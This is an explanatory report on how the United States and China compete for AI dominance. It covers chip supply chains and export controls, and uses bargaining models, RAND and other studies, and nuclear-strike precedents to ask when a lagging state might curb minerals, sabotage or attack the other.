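# How a rival might answer a race for AI dominance: mineral export curbs, sabotage and attacks on chip supply

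## What is the race for AI dominance, and what supplies does it depend on?

The race for AI dominance is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and stay ahead. Dominance means a lead large and lasting enough to give one state a decisive military or economic advantage. The leader would have to turn its best model into weapons, economic growth or still better AI faster than anyone else could copy it, so having the best model for half a year would not be enough on its own.

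People who discuss AI dominance usually have in mind AI well beyond today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems already do much of the engineering inside AI companies. If better systems speed up the research that produces their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion. A country a few months ahead at the start could be far ahead by the end, and some writers think it could then dominate the world.

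Others expect much less because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and factories, and spies might copy any advantage before it mattered much. A lead of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion but would probably matter little without one. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI have since fallen fast, and that many people now expect it within a decade.

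US officials describe AI development as a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice President Vance promised in Paris in February 2025 to "safeguard America's advantage". *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with that pledge, and a Hudson Institute analysis by David Feith has "American dominance" in its title. Companies use similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged policymakers to "lock in" a lead over China by 2028, partly through tighter controls on the computing power available to Chinese labs. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such controls, though that does not make its argument wrong.

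Some analysts deny that there is a single race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of industry constraints as well as policy. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, gives the fullest version of this view in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which finds that Beijing emphasizes deployment. Its "AI+" plan wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, a vague target that concerns use rather than the frontier. Goujon and colleagues also doubt that the United States can lock in a lead, since the technology and its markets keep shifting.

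The denial is too broad if it covers Chinese companies. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, told employees in July 2026 that the company remained committed to AGI, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, has the same aim. The emphasis on deployment is partly a response to a chip shortage, so it could change if the shortage eased. A government can also act because it fears a rival's dominance, even if the rival isn't seeking it.

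### From ore to data centre

The race depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Advanced chips in data centres supply compute, and producing it takes a long chain of firms in several countries. A chokepoint is a stage of this chain that one state or firm controls and that others cannot quickly replace.

**Raw materials.** Chips consist mostly of silicon, but the machines that make them and the buildings that house them need many other materials. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency counts as strategic, according to Goujon and colleagues. Its dominance in refining matters more than its mining. The list includes rare earths, 17 metallic elements used in polishing agents, other industrial goods and strong magnets, including those in chipmaking tools. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, a by-product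 of zinc that goes into the glass core of fibre-optic cable. One rack of AI chips can require dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack.

**Design and tools.** American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, using software that the United States and its allies monopolise. The next step is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines (Kumar, 2026, *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*). American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, along with Tokyo Electron of Japan, sell many of the other tools, which deposit thin layers of material and etch them away.

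Foreign firms still hold about three quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment, and its chip plants rely on them for spare parts and servicing as well as new machines. China is least self-sufficient in lithography but is catching up in other kinds of tools. By late 2025, the Chinese supplier Naura was outselling Tokyo Electron in China.

A **fab** is a factory that makes chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, by Kumar's count, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. Export controls, which forbid certain exports or require a government licence for them, bar Chinese designers from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC. They depend instead on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that can make "7-nanometre" chips. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, and SMIC cannot go below 7 without losing many chips to defects, while TSMC is moving most of its capacity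 to 2 nanometres and below. TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres alone is more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer.

Even so, processors may not be China's tightest limit. Goujon and colleagues calculate that, on pessimistic assumptions, China's fabs could make enough processors for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. If half the output worked and half the 7-nanometre capacity went to AI, the number would exceed 6 million. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

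**Memory.** An AI processor sits idle unless data reaches it fast enough, so designers surround it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, have roughly 85% of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. The United States bans HBM sales to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was aiming to mass-produce one generation, HBM3, in 2026, but has not yet shown that it can.

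Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would match Nvidia in memory but still produce only about 11% as much computing power.

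**Packaging** then joins the processor and memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. TSMC does much of this work for Nvidia, so a processor made outside Taiwan may still have to be finished at a plant there.

**Data centres.** Finished chips need buildings, cooling, cable and a lot of electricity. American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, against about 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so those 280 gigawatts would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia's system. That would still be enough to match American compute if China had the chips.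 Tian and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) also identifies power as the area where China is ahead. In the United States, the obstacles are permits, grid connections and equipment backlogs.

Neither the United States nor China controls the whole chip supply chain. The American lead in chips depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese fabs, Korean memory and materials refined in China. China's own fabs are meant to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, but they need foreign tools. Each country can therefore hurt the other by cutting off supplies, and each has a reason to build replacements before that happens.

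### Where the two countries stood in late 2026

American labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the strongest models. The writer Dan Wang put their lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, which the Hoover Institution published in November 2026. Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper figure in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests, every model to advance the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months.

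*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure and a lag measured in months can both be right. The percentage compares scores on one day, while the lag is how long the follower needs to reach a score the leader already has. When both sides score near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can take a long time to close. The lag is a better measure of dominance because it shows how long only the leader has a capability.

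China's strength is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the most advanced models. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, training one model on another's output.

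Observers disagree about whether China is catching up. In September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed saw Chinese labs under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The American advantage is much clearer in compute, on which much depends. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions by a lack of computing power.

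Wang put American compute at roughly seven times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at nine times and considered this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over research work, more compute means more AI researchers running more experiments at once. It also means more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the armed forces.

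A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the scale. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

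Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow by about three quarters by early 2028. Comparing individual sites shows that China has nothing close to the largest American installation, but it cannot establish the ratio between the two countries' totals.

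The gap in new production is wider than the gap in what each country already has. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which puts the figure at 1% to 2% of American output in 2026. Chinese labs do better than domestic production alone would allow because they also use American chips, some smuggled and some rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the labs prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. American decisions could therefore affect a good part of China's computing power.

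### A rival's four means

A state that is behind can try to catch up, slow the leader, or both. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack answers an assault thought to be imminent. Deterrence means discouraging an action by the prospect of punishment or failure, and escalation means moving to a more severe or wider conflict. A rival choosing how to slow an AI programme has to consider how soon each method would work, whether it could deny responsibility, and whether it could undo the damage if the two sides reached a deal.

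| Means | Speed | Deniability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral curbs | Weeks to months, as buyers' stocks run down | None for a published ban, some for slow licensing | High: the state can issue licences again |
| Cyberattack | Immediate once inside, but access may take months | Often high at first | Mixed: backups restore data, not broken machines |
| Covert sabotage | Months of preparation, then sudden | Moderate: agents and tampered parts leave traces | Low: the victim must find and replace what failed |
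| Military strikes | Hours to days | Very low | Very low: rebuilding can take years |

These ratings are rough and vary with the target. A company might recover in days from a cyberattack that wipes its files, but take months to recover from one that wrecks its cooling system.

Mineral export curbs affect chips and data centres that have not been built yet, so a leader with a million chips already running could keep training models while its suppliers looked for germanium. Cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes can disrupt the machines already in use. A rival that thinks it has years may be content with curbs, but one that believes an intelligence explosion has begun would gain little from them.

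Either country could be the attacker. China has more leverage through minerals, and the United States through its control over chips and the tools that make them. Both have cyber forces, spies and missiles.

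## When does fear of a rival's lead make a state attack?

Preventive war is hard to explain if leaders are rational. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee how a war would probably end could agree to a similar outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from this puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* and gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. The first is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and can gain by bluffing about them. The second is that one of the states may be unable to commit itself to keeping the bargain.

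Fearon calls this inability to make a binding promise a commitment problem, and he uses it to explain preventive war. A rising state may sincerely promise to keep to today's terms, but no authority above states can enforce the promise, and once the rising state is stronger it can demand more. The declining state therefore compares a war now with a bargain it expects to get worse, and it may attack a rival that has done nothing hostile.

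Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. He included pre-emptive attacks, where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are similar in that a state that gives way over chip supplies today faces a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

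### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in that period and in every later one. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.2 chance afterwards, because by then its rival will have much better AI. War reduces the declining state's total payoff by 0.1.

If the declining state fights at once, it can expect half of the total prize of 3, minus the cost of war, which gives 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. If it keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole first-period prize of 1. After that, its rival only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3, so the declining state attacks.

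An equal split in all three periods would give each state 1.5, more than the 1.4 each expects from fighting if war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1. The rising state would accept that deal in the first period, but in the second it could cut the declining state's share of the remaining prize from 1 to 0.3, and the declining state could not prevent this.

| Case | Later chance of winning | Cost of war | Fighting at once | Peace, at most | Choice |
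|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Attack |
| Smaller shift | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| Costlier war | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

The declining state is indifferent between fighting now and accepting a deal if its chance of winning will fall to 0.25. It would expect half the prize from fighting in the first period, so a rival that hands over the whole prize in that period gives it an extra 0.5. If its chance of winning then drops by 0.25, it loses 0.25 in each of the two later periods, which cancels the gain. With ten later periods, any drop above 0.05 would be enough to cause war. A lasting AI lead is therefore much more dangerous than a brief one of the same size.

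Raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 does not change the declining state's decision to attack. It makes fighting now less attractive, but it also weakens the state's threat to fight later, which determines what its rival will offer. Above 0.4, that threat is worthless and the offer is already zero, so a higher cost only makes fighting now less attractive. Above 0.5, the declining state prefers peace even if it gets nothing after the first period. The cost of war with a nuclear power could easily exceed 0.5.

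The example assumes that both governments know all the numbers, but nobody knows them for AI. It also assumes that the rising state will use all of its new bargaining power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would find it very difficult to make a credible promise not to if rivals were confident that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. If rivals were unsure, which seems more realistic, even imperfect reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

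### RAND's estimate of the risk

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. Its framework, from the American research organisation RAND, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, how much the state would lose by taking them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes cases where the rival becomes strong enough to make excessive demands without going to war.

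The variables closely match those in the worked example. A shift matters more if it is large and permanent, and an attack is more tempting if it is likely to succeed and the attacker would lose little. The example assumes the last variable, hostility. The atomic bomb was about to make the United States far stronger, but Britain did not consider bombing the Manhattan Project, because it did not expect the United States to use the bomb against it.

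Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings.

A two-period version of the example suggests one explanation for the finding about monopolies, which may seem odd because the state without AGI has more to fear. In the first case, a state is level with its rival and has a 0.5 chance of winning now and 0.2 later. Fighting at once is worth 0.9 and peace up to 1.1, so it waits. In the second case, a state alone has AGI, and its chance will drop from 0.8 to 0.5 when its rival gets AGI too. The drop is the same size, but fighting is worth 1.5 and peace at most 1.4, so it attacks. Its rival has too little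 left to offer, because the monopolist could already expect to win 80% of the prize.

There are more practical reasons too. A government that has AGI can observe what AGI does, while one trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast. AGI might also make an attack easier, for example by finding weaknesses in the rival's networks.

If this is right, the country in the lead is more likely to attack. For now that is the United States, and American analysts have begun to discuss the option. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes and published by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI project to work out at what point it would act and how. It says the government should consider strikes on Chinese data centres in an extreme case, while weighing the risk of a general war.

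The same report gives a reason to think such a case is unlikely. Stokes thinks turning AGI into wealth and military power could sometimes be unworkable. He also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. Theft would reduce the shift in power at far less risk than bombing.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) draws a simpler lesson from the RAND study. He thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma, since telling leaders what AI may do could also make them more willing to attack. Burdette and Demelash put the odds of an attack highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a durable benefit from being first. But a leader could believe all of that and still hold back because an attack would fail or start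 a nuclear war. In the passage Clark quotes, the leaders who "might roll the iron dice" also think they can avoid such a war.

### How strong is China's reason to attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see much more danger. They begin with two assumptions that they attribute to people who want America to race for superintelligence: that it would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect China to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and perhaps to attack data centres and chip plants before the project is finished.

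China would have to weigh American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman think it might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack would lead only to a limited war. Having non-nuclear options could even make China more likely to attack, because it might expect a milder response. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, although its purpose would be preventive.

They consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject all three. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project on this scale would show up in its energy use, construction and supply chains. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

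The last of these deserves more weight than they give it. A state may prefer to wait even if it doesn't expect to win, provided it thinks it can catch up before the leader does much with its advantage. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, and Chinese developers have several ways to narrow the gap, including distillation and espionage. While those methods remain available, China would give up a fairly good position for a very dangerous one if it attacked.

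According to Katzke and Futerman, racing gains the United States little if Chinese spies can steal American research. Security good enough to stop them would deprive China of a peaceful way to keep up and give it more reason to attack. It would probably also concentrate the work at fewer sites, which would be easier to destroy.

One piece of evidence that a state losing the race would attack is a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This evidence is weak because players in a game do not risk their own cities, and people who have agreed to spend a day on an AI race may take the technology more seriously than a real cabinet would.

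Katzke and Futerman think both countries would do better to hold back. In their model, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should prefer restraint if it thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is above one in nine. The result depends on the low value they give to winning, which reflects the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of tyranny at home. A government that valued winning at 11 would race whatever its rival did, and a promise of restraint would then face the commitment problem again.

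Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that belief in a decisive advantage gives states an incentive for preventive war. Writing with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, they gave more attention to why states might not act on that incentive. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government taking that risk to stop "ostensibly harmless activity".

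Rendall and colleagues still think fear of a rival's lead could make a state attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles close to its coast. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's best AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race for AI dominance could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

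The Cuban missile crisis only partly supports them. President Kennedy accepted a real risk of nuclear war, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted, and he gave the Soviet Union time to withdraw. He also had photographs of the missiles from American spy planes, whereas an intelligence explosion inside a company's data centres would be much harder to photograph. A government might learn of it only from rumours, intercepted messages or a sudden run of new results.

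### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

How much China and the United States have to fear from each other's AI depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still protect them. Fearon thinks they would. In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to help a state seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

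Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear power can destroy them without winning on the battlefield first. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by running risks, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Economic growth from AI would help a state in a conventional war, but much less in a nuclear crisis.

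The state with AGI would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one blow or defend itself almost perfectly against them to escape retaliation. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. AGI might be very good at combining sensor data, but thousands of machines and people would also have to work as intended, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The target could make a strike harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and giving its officers printed tables of random codes.

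Perfect defence looks even harder. An opponent could respond to better missile defences with hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Mind control is the one capability he cannot answer, and he is "not sure what could be done" if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the officers in charge of nuclear weapons.

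Fearon's argument changes two numbers in the worked example. The declining state's position weakens less than it fears, because its nuclear weapons still work, and the damage from war remains enormous. Either change could be enough to keep the peace. He concludes that one state dominating the others is not likely enough to justify preventive attacks, and he worries more about AGI helping terrorists make biological weapons.

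Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can make this kind of prediction. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Fearon doubts the value of trying to define something that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

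That is a fair reply to anyone who says the risk is zero, but a weaker one to Fearon's specific points, since even a superintelligence would need physical sensors and missiles and could not rehearse a nuclear strike. Timing is a bigger weakness in his case, because many of his countermeasures would take years to build and an intelligence explosion might take months. The leader would also need time to turn ideas into weapons, but neither side could be sure who would be ready first.

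Mistaken beliefs could also start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to attack.

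The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more common. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other. She argues that a quick and transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and states cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent as well as quick, but competitors usually have strong reasons to keep their best work secret.

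### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has attacked another to stop it from developing AGI. Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent, because they too could cause a sudden and lasting shift in the balance of power.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. The attack fits the theory well. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make a nuclear bomb and that Saddam Hussein might use the bomb against Israel. The reactor was a single target within reach of Israeli aircraft. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate.

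The raid destroyed the reactor but did not end the programme. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons capability and that the attack prompted a secret and much more determined effort. An attack on an AI programme could have a similar effect. It would destroy chips, but most of the researchers would probably survive, copies of the models might too, and the government would have a new reason to support the programme.

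The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be very dangerous. In July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department analysis in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

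This also fits the theory. The expected shift in power came to look smaller, and the drawbacks of an attack looked serious. But the case shows how much depends on judgement, since Kennedy and the State Department disagreed sharply about what the same programme would mean. Kennedy's fears about Chinese hostility were also soon out of date. By 1972 President Nixon was in Beijing, seeking China's help against the Soviet Union.

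Two famous cases cannot show what usually happens. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) compiled attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000, and cases where a government seriously considered one. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the other country before, if their foreign policies diverged widely, and if the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic. All three factors affect how threatening a rival seems, so the results support the RAND study's emphasis on expected hostility. The results are also a reason to take the possibility of an American attack on China seriously, since the two countries fought in Korea and China is an autocracy. There were few actual attacks, however, and governments may keep their deliberations secret for decades.

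Nuclear programmes also show the danger of acting on poor information. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can secretly invest in weapons. If its rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing and peace holds. If the rival cannot, it may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes against a state that is not building weapons. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AI project is ambiguous in much the same way, because the same data centre can serve chatbots and train a military model.

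Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 all suffered strikes on nuclear sites, and none had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and each could retaliate against the other's cities. This is the most important difference between those cases and a race for AI dominance, and it makes open war less likely than the earlier strikes might suggest.

A state that would lose too much by going to war still has an incentive to slow its rival down. In the worked example, a declining state that could keep its chance of winning at 0.5 would receive 0.9 over the last two periods instead of 0.3, so it should accept a loss of up to 0.6 for a measure that was certain to work. If war would reduce its payoff by 0.6, enough to deter it from attacking, the measure would still be worth 0.4, or 0.2 with an even chance of working. Any expected loss from the victim's retaliation would count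 toward these limits.

Mineral curbs and covert sabotage are attempts to cause this kind of delay without a war. A government that would never bomb a nuclear power's data centres might still withhold germanium or tamper with a cooling system. The best-known example of sabotage from the nuclear field is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

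## Do American chip controls and talk of AI dominance provoke China?

Chip export controls are the main American effort to slow Chinese AI, and they affect the risk of an attack in two opposite ways. Having less compute weakens China, which should make it more cautious. But if China expects the United States to pull further ahead, it has more reason to act early, and American officials encourage that expectation when they promise dominance.

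### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. After that, China needed a licence to buy the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and Washington would usually refuse one. A year later the Bureau changed the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had weakened to stay within them. According to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to restrict technology that China could use "to modernize its military capabilities".

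In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and expanded the extraterritorial controls, which cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline. The firm's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* reports that on the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's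 Ascend chips could break American export law, with penalties up to imprisonment.

Policy towards China itself went back and forth. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in the summer. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The largest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

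### The rule of November 2026

Ten months later the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. It released the measure for public inspection on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. The rule mainly targets rented computing, which had let Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips use them over the internet in data centres in third countries.

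The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced AI chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" compute to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

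The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

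The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are largely exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

A less noticed change affects fabs and packaging plants outside China. They already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The Bureau has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have a foreign fab make an AI chip by presenting it as something else.

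The stated purpose of the controls has broadened since 2023. The Bureau still gives military and intelligence reasons, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, but it also says the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington now wants to hold back Chinese AI in general. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Beijing could hardly see it as the work of a single office.

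China responded on 17 November. Its Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman accusing Washington of extending its laws beyond its borders.

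The November threat was stronger than China's reaction in June. When the Commerce Department moved to close chip "loopholes" that month, the ministry only opposed the step and urged a correction, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). But the threat was conditional and named no measure. It also came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, so it may have been partly a bargaining move.

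### What do Chinese leaders believe about AI?

Chip controls should matter most to a government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power. In its official statements, the Chinese government takes AI very seriously as a source of national strength, but it emphasizes using AI far more than reaching AGI.

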